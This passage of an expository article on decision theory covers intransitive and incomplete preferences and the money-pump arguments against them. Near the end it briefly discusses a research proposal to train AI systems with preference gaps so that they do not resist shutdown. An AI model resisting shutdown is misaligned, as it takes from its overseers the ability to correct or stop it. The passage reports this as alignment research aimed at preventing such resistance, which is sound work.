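It does not show which of the original judgements is wrong. Nebel tentatively treats the series as a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Broome's doubts about large numbers are a reason to doubt the comparison between Z and A. He argues that such numbers are "beyond intuition", so we have to rely on theory, as engineers do when they build a suspension bridge. Rachels's 10<sup>50</sup> years is about 10<sup>40</sup> times the age of the universe, and nobody can imagine what mild pain for that long would be like. If agony is a thousand times as bad as mild pain, a year of agony is only as bad as a thousand years of mild pain, so Z is far worse than A.

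But spectrum arguments do not need such large numbers. Doubling one minute of agony 25 times gives a duration of about 64 years, which fits into a human life. However, it is less obvious that 64 years with a painful hangnail would be better than a minute of agony, and someone who would choose the minute does not have cyclic preferences.

Voorhoeve's *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"* (2008) explains the judgements psychologically. When two options are similar in one respect and very different in another, people tend to decide by the second. They therefore ignore the small drop in intensity at each step, although 25 such drops reduce agony to the pain of a hangnail. This is close to the rule that produced cycles in Tversky's experiments. Voorhoeve concludes that we should distrust these preferences because they may result from bias. The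 explanation weakens the case for giving up transitivity on the basis of intuition alone, though it doesn't prove that the preferences are mistaken.

### Regret

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, in which a person choosing between two gambles considers how she will feel about the one she turns down.

| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
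|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| C | $20 | $0 | $10 |

For simplicity, let the utility of each prize be its value in dollars. She prefers A to B if

Σ *p*<sub>s</sub> *Q*(*a*<sub>s</sub> − *b*<sub>s</sub>) > 0,

where *p*<sub>s</sub> is the probability of each result *s* of the roll, and *a*<sub>s</sub> and *b*<sub>s</sub> are what A and B then pay. The function *Q* makes large differences count for more than their share. For example, if *Q* squares each difference and keeps its sign, missing $20 is four times as bad as missing $10.

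If she chooses A over B, she gets $10 less on four of the six numbers and $20 more on the other two. The squared differences, with their signs kept, are −100, −100 and +400, so she prefers A. The same three values appear when she compares B with C and C with A, so she also prefers B to C and C to A. Someone who counted the rolls on which each gamble wins would have the opposite cycle. The cycle would disappear if a difference twice as large counted exactly twice as much, which is the condition Tversky had found for this kind of comparison.

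The economist Paul Anand, who defended intransitive preferences in the 1990s, argued that a person like this has done nothing irrational. She knows the payoffs, makes no mistake in her reasoning, and has a good reason for each choice. Her preference for A over B depends on how those two gambles compare roll by roll, and that comparison does not commit her to a view about A and C.

*Q* isn't even necessary for such a case. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions a person who prefers one die to another if it is more likely to win. Suppose that two players each roll a die and the higher number wins:

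- **Red die:** 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4
- **White die:** 3 on every side
- **Blue die:** 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5

Three dice can be numbered so that red beats white two times in three, white beats blue two times in three, and blue beats red five times in nine. A player who can take either of two of these dice, leaving the other to her opponent, should choose intransitively: red over white, white over blue, and blue over red.

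Yet it is doubtful that the player has cyclic preferences. She wants to win, and her chance of winning with the red die depends on whether she plays it against white or blue. The same reply applies to the gambles. Each gives an equal chance of $0, $10 and $20, so they are the same lottery in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The woman can prefer one to another only because she cares about what she might have had. If so, winning $10 when she could have won $20 is a different outcome for her from winning $10 when she could not have won more, and A is a different option when the alternative is B than when it is C.

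### Redescribing the options

Distinguishing options more finely can also make many other choices that look inconsistent consistent. A polite guest takes an apple from a full bowl, but takes nothing when only one apple is left. She has reversed her preference if her options are just "an apple" and "nothing", but not if taking the last apple counts as a different option from taking one of many.

In Broome's best-known case, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice's preferences form a cycle. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to refuse. If we split staying at home into two options, his preferences are transitive. From best to worst, he ranks staying at home after refusing Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying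 at home after refusing mountaineering.

But anyone's choices can be made consistent with transitivity by redescribing the options. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. We can describe each option together with the alternative on offer, so that "B when the alternative was A" and "B when the alternative was C" are different options. No option then appears in more than one of the three choices. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an option, so no set of pairwise choices described this way could violate it. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises attempts to save transitivity in this way, and credits Broome with the warning that they can make it vacuous.

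Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is arguably a good reason to care which invitation Maurice refused, so his two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes. But the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences over lumps of sugar has no reason to treat a cup with two lumps as a different outcome depending on which other cup was on offer, because it tastes the same and contains the same sugar either way. Her preferences therefore remain cyclic.

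With this limit, however, we have to decide which preferences are rational before we can apply transitivity. Broome uses this point to argue against the moderate Humean view, which holds that rationality requires a person's preferences to be consistent but doesn't otherwise restrict what they prefer. If he is right, requiring consistency alone rules out almost no preferences.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the Humean. It argues that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot determine whether a description is legitimate. That would require a separate theory of representation. *Money-Pump Arguments* likewise defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. On this approach, Maurice's cowardice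 is relevant if he cares about it, whether or not he should.

This keeps the axiom from being empty only if we can find out what a person cares about without looking at the choices we are trying to explain, and often we can. Suppose Maurice will stay at home whichever invitation he receives. If he would pay a little to be invited to Rome instead of the mountains, his two ways of staying at home really are different to him. The coffee drinker would pay nothing to change the other cup on the tray if she were getting two lumps anyway. A person with a very strange concern could still pass this test and escape the charge of inconsistency, which Humeans have to accept but Broome doesn't have to.

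### Goods and the actions that obtain them

Georgescu-Roegen had a version of the same idea long before this debate. In *Utility*, he argued that people choose a bundle of goods together with the action that obtains it. He was replying to economists who advised poor countries and complained that the local people were "irrational". He thought these economists had started with the harmless principle that each person acts as he desires and replaced it, without saying so, with the principle that each person desires only commodities.

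In Georgescu-Roegen's theory, people value goods according to their own tastes and value the actions by which they obtain them according to their culture. In traditional societies the action often matters more than the goods. He did not consider this irrational, but he admitted that a theory of such choices would be far more complex than modern utility theory.

Suppose a villager chooses a sack of rice over a bolt of cloth at the market, and the cloth over a goat. But when a trader offers him a sack of rice for the goat he has at home, he refuses. An economist who records only the goods will find a cycle. The goat at home was a wedding present, and selling a gift is shameful in his village. Rice he gets by selling a gift is therefore a different option from rice he buys at the market.

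Redescribing options this way is less open to abuse than adding the alternatives to each option's description, because other people can observe the action and the custom applies to more than one choice. If the explanation is correct, the villager should also refuse cloth for the goat he was given, but accept rice for a goat he raised himself. If he refuses the rice in both cases, the custom does not explain his choices, and the economist should look for another reason or conclude that his preferences are cyclic.

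## The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences

The self-torturer has a reason for each of his preferences. The money-pump argument is meant to show, without disputing those reasons one at a time, that anyone who acts on a whole cycle of preferences would in some possible situation pay for something they could have kept for free. If paying in that way is irrational, then according to the argument, so is the cycle.

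### Mr. S. and the department head

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey came close to this argument in "Truth and Probability" (1926). The essay is mostly about degrees of belief, but Ramsey counted the transitivity of preference among the laws that a consistent person obeys. If someone broke these laws, their choices would depend on how the options were presented, which Ramsey thought absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could bet against such a person and win whatever happened. Philosophers still disagree about whether the inconsistency or the loss of money is what matters.

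Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave the first example that involves only preferences. A cynical department head offers a certain Mr. S. a choice of three jobs:

| Job | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. He chooses by salary unless the salaries are close, in which case he chooses by rank. Tversky later tested this rule with gambles.

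Davidson and colleagues first objected to these preferences because a rational choice, in their view, is one to which the person prefers no other option, and Mr. S. has no such choice. This objection doesn't depend on his losing money. They then described the department head selling to him. Mr. S. pays $25 to get B rather than C, and another $25 to get A rather than B. The department head then calls him back, having realised that Mr. S. prefers C to A.

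They credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. *Money-Pump Arguments* retells the story with a dean who charges $20. It expresses doubt that the 1955 paper was meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. The original story may only have illustrated that he would regret any job he took.

The first objection is not decisive, because Mr. S. could use another rule when he has more than two options. Under one such rule, he rejects an option only if he prefers some other option both to it and to everything he prefers it to. He may then take any of the three jobs. But he may not take A with a fee when he could have A without one, because he prefers the free version both to the costly one and to everything he prefers the costly one to. A person with cyclic preferences can therefore choose from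 a list in a way that isn't completely arbitrary.

### The simple pump

Suppose that Mr. S. already has job A, and that he would rather pay $20 for A than have B for free. The department head makes him three offers in turn:

1. He can swap A for C. He prefers C, so he accepts.
2. He can swap C for B. He prefers B, so he accepts.
3. He can swap B for A if he pays $20. He prefers A even at that price, so he accepts.

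He is a full professor again and $20 poorer. If his preferences stay the same, the department head can start again.

Mr. S. loses money because he treats each offer as if it were his last choice. Planning ahead doesn't prevent the loss if he ignores what he will want later. He might plan to make the first two swaps and stop at B, which the rule for longer lists allows. But once he has B, he still prefers paying $20 for A to keeping B, so he drops the plan and pays.

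In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who sees where the trades are leading can stop trading. A defender of the argument cannot reply that Mr. S. does not know what is coming, because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than they do. The loss counts against his preferences only if he knows the whole series of offers from the start. But in that case he can use backward induction, working out what he would do last and then reasoning back to the present:

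- **Third offer:** he would have B, and would pay $20 for A.
- **Second offer:** accepting would therefore lead to A minus $20, while refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
- **First offer:** accepting would therefore lead to C, while refusing would leave him with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

Someone who looks ahead swaps once, stops at C and pays nothing. The simple pump works only on people who do not look ahead, and their mistake may be short-sightedness rather than their preferences.

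### Pumps that foresight does not stop

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works on people who look ahead. It has the same offers and three rounds as before, but if Mr. S. refuses an offer, the department head repeats it in the next round.

In the last round, Mr. S. will accept whichever offer he gets. If he has accepted both earlier offers, he will pay $20 to swap B for A. If he has accepted one, he will swap C for B, and if he has refused both, he will swap A for C. In the second round, if he has C, accepting leads to A minus $20 and refusing leads to B. If he still has A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. He would accept in either case, so in the first round he is choosing between A minus $20 and B. He accepts and ends up paying the $20.

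This reasoning relies on the doubtful assumption that Mr. S. trusts himself to choose rationally even after a mistake. If accepting the first offer is rational, he could reach some of the later rounds only by making a mistake, and one mistake may lead to others. Suppose he expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would become muddled, refuse every later offer and be left with C. He prefers B, which he would get by refusing the first offer, so he refuses. His expectation is consistent, because accepting is now the mistake, and he expects to become muddled only after a mistake.

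In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this problem by putting the payment first. Mr. S. starts with A, and the series of offers ends as soon as he accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | A minus $20 | He gets the second offer |
| Second | B | He gets the third offer |
| Third | C | He keeps A |

At the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second offer, refusing would lead to C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. At the first offer, refusing would lead to B, and he prefers A minus $20 to B, so he pays the $20. Yet he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

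We need not assume anything about how Mr. S. would behave after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. Then he would still be rational when the second offer came. If refusing that offer were rational too, he would take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing it can't be rational, and he would take B. He prefers A minus $20 to B, however, so refusing the first offer was not rational.

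The same method works for longer cycles. The exploiter first offers to leave the person alone for a small fee, then offers each of the other options in turn.

It can also produce enormous losses. Suppose Mr. S. would always pay one cent more for the job he prefers, however much he had already paid. The last offer is then C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, and the one before that is A for three cents. If the series is long enough, the first offer is A for $1,000,000.02, and by the same reasoning he should accept it. There are about a hundred million offers in the series, but the department head has to make only the first. This version is much less realistic than the others, because a man who earns $5,000 a year would probably stop caring about rank long before he had paid a million dollars, and his preferences would then no longer be cyclic.

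Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), gives a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and has one portion of each. A trader offers to swap her apples for cherries, then cherries for bananas, and then bananas for apples if she pays him a cent. She prefers to make each swap whether or not she makes the other two, but after all three she has the same fruit and one cent less.

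This requires that she never tires of more of the same fruit. It also requires goods that come in portions, so it does not apply to Mr. S., who can't hold three professorships. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that one swap might affect how she responds to the next. The pump with the payment first is therefore the better argument, and the rest of the debate is best judged against it.

### Small costs, full knowledge and self-prediction

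The argument assumes that a person who prefers one option to another will make some small sacrifice to get it. The sacrifice does not have to be money, so the assumption can hold even for the coffee drinker who is cutting down on sugar and might not pay even a cent to have one lump rather than two. An exploiter can get her to accept extra sugar instead, by offering one lump plus a few grains. She prefers this to two lumps, because she can't taste the difference and it contains less sugar, but she likes it less than one lump alone.

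Another possible exception is a person who cares only about whole cents and whose preference for A over B is worth less than a cent to him. *Money-Pump Arguments* suggests charging him a small chance of losing a cent. Someone who would not accept any cost, or any chance of a cost, to get A instead of B can hardly be said to prefer A, so this premise is safe.

Mr. S. must also be convinced that the later offers will come. If he thinks the department head is bluffing, he should refuse the first offer, because he expects to keep A for free. The department head would have to carry out the threat, which would cost the university $500 a year in salary if Mr. S. took B. This makes the pump hard to set up in practice, but the argument requires only that such a case be possible.

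His preferences must also stay the same. Davidson and colleagues treated a preference as a lasting disposition, and a person's choices only as evidence of it. The man whose choice of lunch depends on the weather might pay for swaps on three successive days and end up with the soup he started with. He has lost money because his tastes changed, though each swap gave him what he wanted at the time.

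The premise about self-prediction is more controversial. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, Isaac Levi (2002) argued that money-pump arguments fail to prove that preferences must be acyclic. He accepted arguments about what a person would choose at a single moment, but not about a series of choices. He held more generally that people cannot predict a choice while still deliberating about it.

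This view presents a dilemma for the money-pump argument. If Mr. S. can settle all three choices now, he can decide to refuse every offer and keep A. If he cannot, keeping A is not one of his present options, so he does not give up anything he could have had by paying $20.

Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) defends arguments about a series of choices against Levi's objections. The second half of the dilemma is the weaker one. Mr. S. deliberates only about the first offer and predicts only his responses to the later ones, so he does not have to deliberate about and predict the same choice. Nobody will prevent him from refusing the later offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes a similar point: the only reason he cannot count on keeping A is that his preferences are cyclic. A smoker might pay for a locked cabinet because she knows that her preferences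 will change when the craving starts, whereas Mr. S. has to protect himself from preferences he has throughout.

### Sticking to a plan

The first half of Levi's dilemma resembles the best-known reply to the money pump, resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book. Quinn recommended it to the self-torturer the same year. Mr. S. can decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do so. He then keeps A for free, which he prefers to paying $20 for it.

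*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects every explanation it considers for how he could do this. His decision is unlikely to make him unable to accept the later offers, since people who adopt a plan can usually still depart from it. If he had some way of binding himself, it would be an extra option at the start, and the department head could charge more than $20 for it.

Perhaps he comes to prefer A to C once he has made his plan. That would save his money, but only because his preferences would no longer be cyclic. In the book's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". A milder resolution, to follow his plan unless he prefers not to, doesn't help him, because at the third offer he prefers C.

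The reply that best preserves his cyclic preferences is that he still prefers C to A but refuses C because of his plan. According to the book, this is irrational because his preferences already reflect everything he cares about, including any value he places on keeping to plans. His reason for refusing the offers was to avoid ending up with A minus $20 or with B. At the third offer neither outcome is still possible, so he would be turning down a job he prefers for no reason.

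A defender of McClennen can answer that a plan is useless if people abandon it at its last step. Mr. S. has A at the third offer only because he planned to refuse C. It also seems odd to say that the man who keeps his $20 has chosen irrationally while the man who pays has made no mistake in his choices.

The disagreement is about whether rationality applies to each choice or to the plan as a whole. The money pump cannot settle it, because one of its premises is that only what Mr. S. can still get should matter to him. But resolute choice is a limited defence of cyclic preferences, because Mr. S. protects himself by acting as if he preferred A to C for as long as the offers last.

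### Remembering what one gave up

The assumption that only the remaining options matter also seems to ignore memory. *A confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, points out that the standard argument assumes past trades do not affect whether the agent now wants to trade. In the simple pump, Mr. S. may remember that he had A for free an hour ago and refuse to buy it back. He generally prefers A for $20 to B, but he prefers B to paying for a job he gave away.

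*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that he is letting a sunk cost influence him. When he gets the third offer, he can no longer have A for free, so it's irrational to care that he once could. But plenty of people do care about such things. Someone who has given away a coat may refuse to buy it back from a charity shop, even though she would pay the same price for an identical coat elsewhere. This may be foolish, but it isn't obviously inconsistent.

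Memory helps Mr. S. less when he pays first, because he has not given anything up yet. The thought of paying for what he could keep would have to bother him so much that he would rather end up with B. The book answers that he knows he will not keep A, so he should regard it as already lost. This is less convincing than the point about sunk costs, because he can still keep A by refusing three times.

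Both answers limit what a rational person may care about, as Broome did when he decided which outcomes count as different. The book acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. A Humean, who thinks a rational person may care about anything, must admit that someone who strongly dislikes paying for what he could have kept would escape the pump. But such a person cares about how he got a job as well as which job he has. His preferences may not be cyclic once they take both into account, and if they aren't, he is not a counterexample to the claim that rational preferences are acyclic.

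The self-regulation defence is associated with Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). A self-regulating person avoids, where possible, any step that could lead to a result he would have rejected in a direct choice among everything available at the start. Mr. S. would have rejected A minus $20, since he could have had A for nothing. He therefore refuses the first offer and takes B at the second.

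*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump for this case too. Suppose the university assigns the three jobs by lot, with an equal chance of each, and the department head offers to leave Mr. S. alone for $20. If he refuses, the department head will offer him a different job for $40 after the draw: C if he has drawn A, A if he has drawn B, and B if he has drawn C. In each case he prefers the new job even at that price, so he would pay. Refusing the first offer gives him the same equal chance of the three jobs, but costs him $40 instead of $20.

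Self-regulation can't help him. In a direct choice he would have rejected both the lottery minus $20 and the lottery minus $40, because he could have had the lottery for free. Since he expects to end up with one or the other, he pays $20 to avoid paying $40. This is the hardest pump to dismiss, because his decision to pay does not depend on comparing one job with another. A resolute person could still escape it by refusing both offers.

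### A practical cost or a sign of inconsistency

The argument is weak if read as practical advice to get rid of cyclic preferences because they cost money. Hardly anyone will meet an exploiter who knows their preferences and can convince them that a fixed series of offers is coming. If Mr. S. cares a great deal about both rank and salary, $20 might be a small price for continuing to judge jobs as he does. The losses in real trading experiments add little support for the advice, because most of them came from wrong prices rather than cyclic preferences.

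*Money-Pump Arguments* relies instead on the principle that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. The idea is that whether people are rational should not depend on which situations they happen to face.

Under this principle, a preference can cost someone money without being irrational. Suppose a tyrant fines everyone whose preferences are transitive. The people he fines lose money because of their preferences, but they never choose to pay for something they could have kept without paying, so they violate no requirement of rationality.

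Missing out on a sure gain is not enough to show irrationality either. Suppose an exploiter offers a woman one dollar, then a second, and so on without end. She can stop at any point and keep the money, but if she accepts every offer, she must return it all and pay an extra dollar. It may seem that she should accept each offer, because she prefers more money to less. If so, the money-pump argument would wrongly count this ordinary preference as irrational.

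But if rationality required her to accept every offer, she could predict this at the start, see that she would end up paying, and refuse the first offer. Rationality therefore cannot require her to accept them all. She will still miss a sure gain, because wherever she stops, she could have had another dollar, but so will everyone in her position, whatever their preferences.

For the same reason, a pump by the philosopher John Cantwell is less effective than it looks. Mr. S. first picks any of the three jobs, and then has the chance to pay to swap it for the one he prefers to it. Whichever job he picks first, he ends up paying for one he could have picked for free. But he may prefer that job to the one he had originally, so it isn't clear that anyone has exploited him.

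The alternative to the practical reading is that the loss reveals an existing inconsistency. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who said of betting losses that the point is the person's contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction, not the risk of losing. Holding such opinions is irrational even if nobody ever takes advantage of them.

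Lewis's explanation does not transfer easily to cyclic preferences. Mr. S. would rather not swap A for B, and he has no conflicting opinion about that swap. Deriving one from his preferences for B over C and for C over A assumes that preferences are transitive, which Temkin doubts and the argument is supposed to prove.

When the payment comes first, the pump involves a different conflict, which does not require that assumption. Mr. S. ranks A above A minus $20 and knows that he can keep A by refusing three offers, yet he pays. But the cycle produces this conflict only because he decides about each offer when it comes.

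In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Rabinowicz argues that an exploiter can take advantage of a competent reasoner only if the reasoner makes decisions one at a time. Someone who made them all together could have cyclic preferences without losing anything. But deciding everything together takes a lot of effort, especially when the choices are years apart, and acyclic preferences make it unnecessary. A man who ranked the three jobs consistently could consider each of the department head's offers separately and never pay for a job he could have kept.

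Rabinowicz concludes that people who decide as they go along have a reason to avoid cyclic preferences. This conclusion is more modest than that of *Money-Pump Arguments*, but it is easier to defend. To show that such preferences are irrational for everyone, one would also have to show that it is always irrational to refuse a preferred option for the sake of a plan.

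## Incomplete preferences and intransitive indifference

The money pump works against Mr. S. because his strict preferences among the jobs form a cycle. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates transitivity without such a cycle. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

An argument against cyclic preferences does not apply to her. Suppose she has a cup with three lumps, and an exploiter offers her three lumps for a fee, then one lump, then two lumps. At the last offer she might take two lumps or keep three. She refuses one lump at the second offer because refusing leads to a cup she likes at least as much and perhaps more. She also refuses to pay at the first offer, because she expects to end up with two or three lumps for free.

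### Intransitivity without a cycle

Small payments can make her preferences cyclic. Suppose one lump comes with two cents, two lumps come with one cent, and three lumps come with nothing. She prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because in each case she cannot taste the difference and gets an extra cent. But if the sweeter taste is worth more than two cents to her, she prefers three lumps to one. The exploiter can now use the pump in which she pays first.

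This argument assumes that if a person is indifferent between two options, adding a small gain to one makes her prefer it. Someone who rejects transitivity may reject that too, as the traveller does if she is indifferent between Austin and Boston whether or not Boston costs a dollar. Johan Gustafsson, who later wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore proposed a money pump in 2010 that uses bets. The coffee drinker spins a wheel with three colours, and each bet gives her a different cup for each colour.

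| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

Gustafsson relies on a dominance principle: a person should prefer one bet to another if its result is at least as good for her whatever happens, and better in some case that has a chance of happening. She prefers bet 1's result to bet 2's on red and is indifferent between their results on blue and green, so she should prefer bet 1. In the same way, she should prefer bet 2 to bet 3, and bet 3 to bet 1. Her preferences are therefore cyclic among the bets, though not among the cups. George Schumm's earlier money pump, published in 1987, works only on someone whose indifference is intransitive in three separate respects.

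Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, calls Gustafsson's argument "by no means invalid" but "restricted in scope". The argument requires the coffee drinker to believe that each colour could come up, but an exploiter cannot dictate her beliefs. If she is certain that the wheel will not stop on red, she has no reason to prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and the cycle disappears.

Mongin's deeper objection is that a person's tastes may depend on the event that decides the bet. He imagines a climber who prefers Mont Blanc (4,810 metres) to Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres) but is indifferent between Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and either of them. The climber does not know how able he will be next year. If he is excellent, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if he is mediocre, equally horrible. His preferences are intransitive only if his ability is fair. When the bets depend on his ability,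 he therefore has a strict preference in only one of the three cases, which is not enough for a cycle. Mongin adds that deciding the bets with a coloured wheel would not help, because each colour would still cover three levels of ability and therefore different preferences.

This last step is doubtful. One can compare the bets separately for each of the nine combinations of colour and ability. In the six where the climber is excellent or mediocre, he is indifferent between all the bets. In the other three he has the same pattern of preferences as the coffee drinker, so the cycle returns. Mongin's objection does hold for someone whose tastes depend on the wheel itself, such as his example of a person superstitious about colours. But a money-pump argument needs only a possible case, so it is enough that the person *could* believe the wheel was fair. Gustafsson's pump therefore applies to most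 people with intransitive indifference, provided they accept the dominance principle.

If a dollar does not settle the traveller's choice between Austin and Boston, she can still avoid the conclusion by saying that she has a preference gap rather than being indifferent. The dominance principle then does not apply, because it requires her to rank each result of one bet at least as high as the matching result of the other.

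### Two careers

Suppose a woman has two job offers, one from a law firm at $90,000 a year and one from an orchestra at $60,000. Playing the cello for a living is worth between $10,000 and $40,000 a year to her, and no amount of thought or information would narrow the range. She prefers neither job. If the law firm adds $1,000, she prefers its new offer to its old one, but she still doesn't prefer the new offer to the orchestra's. A raise of $15,000 would make her prefer the law firm.

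No single utility function can represent these preferences, but several together can. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without completeness. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that the agent ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y exactly when

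Σ *P*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *P*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*) for every *u* in *U*.

Representing the woman's preferences takes two functions. Both give a job one point for each $1,000 of salary, but the first adds 10 points for playing the cello and the second adds 40. The law firm scores 90 on both. The orchestra scores 70 on the first and 100 on the second. Neither job scores higher on both functions, so she has no preference between them. An extra $1,000 makes either job better because it raises that job's score on both.

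The set of utility functions also gives an answer to a puzzle about gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides her career. One gamble gives her the law firm on heads and the orchestra on tails, with an extra $1,000 a year in either case. The other swaps the careers and adds no money. However the coin lands, she doesn't prefer either gamble's outcome to the other's. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict here. Statewise Maximality allows her not to prefer the gamble with the extra money. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it, because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes. Both utility functions agree with Stochastic Dominance, since each gives that gamble one more point of expected utility.

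The woman has made no obvious mistake. Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* that economists lost their justification for completeness when they stopped assuming that people choose by comparing quantities of pleasure. If law and music both produced the same pleasure, she could always ask which produced more of it. Without a common measure, she may have several conflicting aims. This criticism applies to Pareto, who stopped measuring pleasure but still assumed completeness.

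There is some evidence that people's preferences have gaps. *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports two experiments in which some people had to choose between real goods and others could pay a small cost to put off choosing. Those who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice. Forcing people to choose may therefore produce some of the inconsistencies that experimenters find.

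### A pump that permits a loss

Suppose the woman holds the law firm's offer at $91,000. A recruiter lets her swap it for the orchestra's offer, and then swap that for the law firm's offer at $90,000. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she ends up with the law firm job at $1,000 less than her original offer.

Her preferences allow this loss but do not require it. She can refuse either swap without giving up anything she prefers, and if she tosses a coin each time, she loses the $1,000 only one time in four. If she looks ahead, she also has a reason to refuse the first swap. That swap might leave her with the law firm at $90,000, which is worse than what she has, and it cannot lead to anything she prefers.

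*Money-Pump Arguments* uses this kind of caution to construct a pump that does force a loss. The book's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on this pump. This time the woman starts with the law firm at $90,000, and the offers end as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Law firm at $89,900 | She gets the second offer |
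| Second | Law firm at $89,800 | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Orchestra at $60,000 | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Orchestra at $59,900 | She keeps the law firm at $90,000 |

At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the orchestra at $59,900, which is worse than the orchestra at $60,000, and could not get her anything better. Being cautious, she would accept it. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between the law firm at $89,800 and the orchestra at $60,000, and again she might take either. So refusing the first offer could leave her with the law firm at $89,800, and could not get her anything she prefers to the law firm at $89,900. She accepts, and loses $100 a year although she could have kept her original offer.

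Gustafsson has to show that this caution is rationally required, not just sensible. Suppose she refuses the orchestra at $60,000 and then accepts it at $59,900. She has paid for something she could have had for free, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. He argues that it must be the earlier one, because by the time of the later choice the $60,000 offer is gone and she has no preference between the remaining options. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person does afterwards, so refusing the orchestra at $60,000 is irrational even if she later keeps the law job.

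He applies this even to someone who is certain how she would choose later, which is hard to accept. If the woman knows she would never take the orchestra at $59,900 after refusing it at $60,000, she risks nothing by refusing.

### A policy for agents with gaps

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AI systems to have certain preference gaps so that they will not resist being shut down. He has also defended a policy that would protect such agents, and people with preference gaps, from money pumps. Anyone following it never chooses an option after turning down one they strictly prefer.

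In the recruiter's pump, if the woman gives up the law firm job at $91,000 for the orchestra job, she won't then take the law firm job at $90,000. She keeps the orchestra job, which she does not rank below her original offer.

The policy also protects her from the pump with four offers. After refusing the law firm at $89,900, she will not take it at $89,800. If she later refuses the orchestra at $60,000, she will not take it at $59,900. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the orchestra at $60,000 or the law firm at $90,000, and she has no reason to pay $100 to avoid either.

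Mr. S. could escape the money pump through resolute choice, but only by refusing a job he preferred. Thornley's policy never requires an agent to act against a preference like this, provided she knows which offers are coming, looks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the woman has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy would make her act against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z but it ruled out Y, which it does only if she prefers X to Y. By transitivity, she would then also prefer X to Z, so both remaining options would be worse than X. She would have foreseen this and would not have turned down X.

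If an offer takes her by surprise, every remaining option may be worse than one she turned down, and she can only take the best that is left. Her loss then comes from not foreseeing the offer, and an agent with complete preferences can lose in the same way.

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers a similar policy of following one's plan unless one prefers not to, and objects that abandoning the plan would not be irrational when one has no preference either way. That may be true, but it does not make keeping to the plan irrational. The woman can follow Thornley's policy without going against any of her preferences, so her gap does not force her to lose money. The money pump against incomplete preferences is therefore much weaker than the one against cyclic preferences.

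### Keeping what one has

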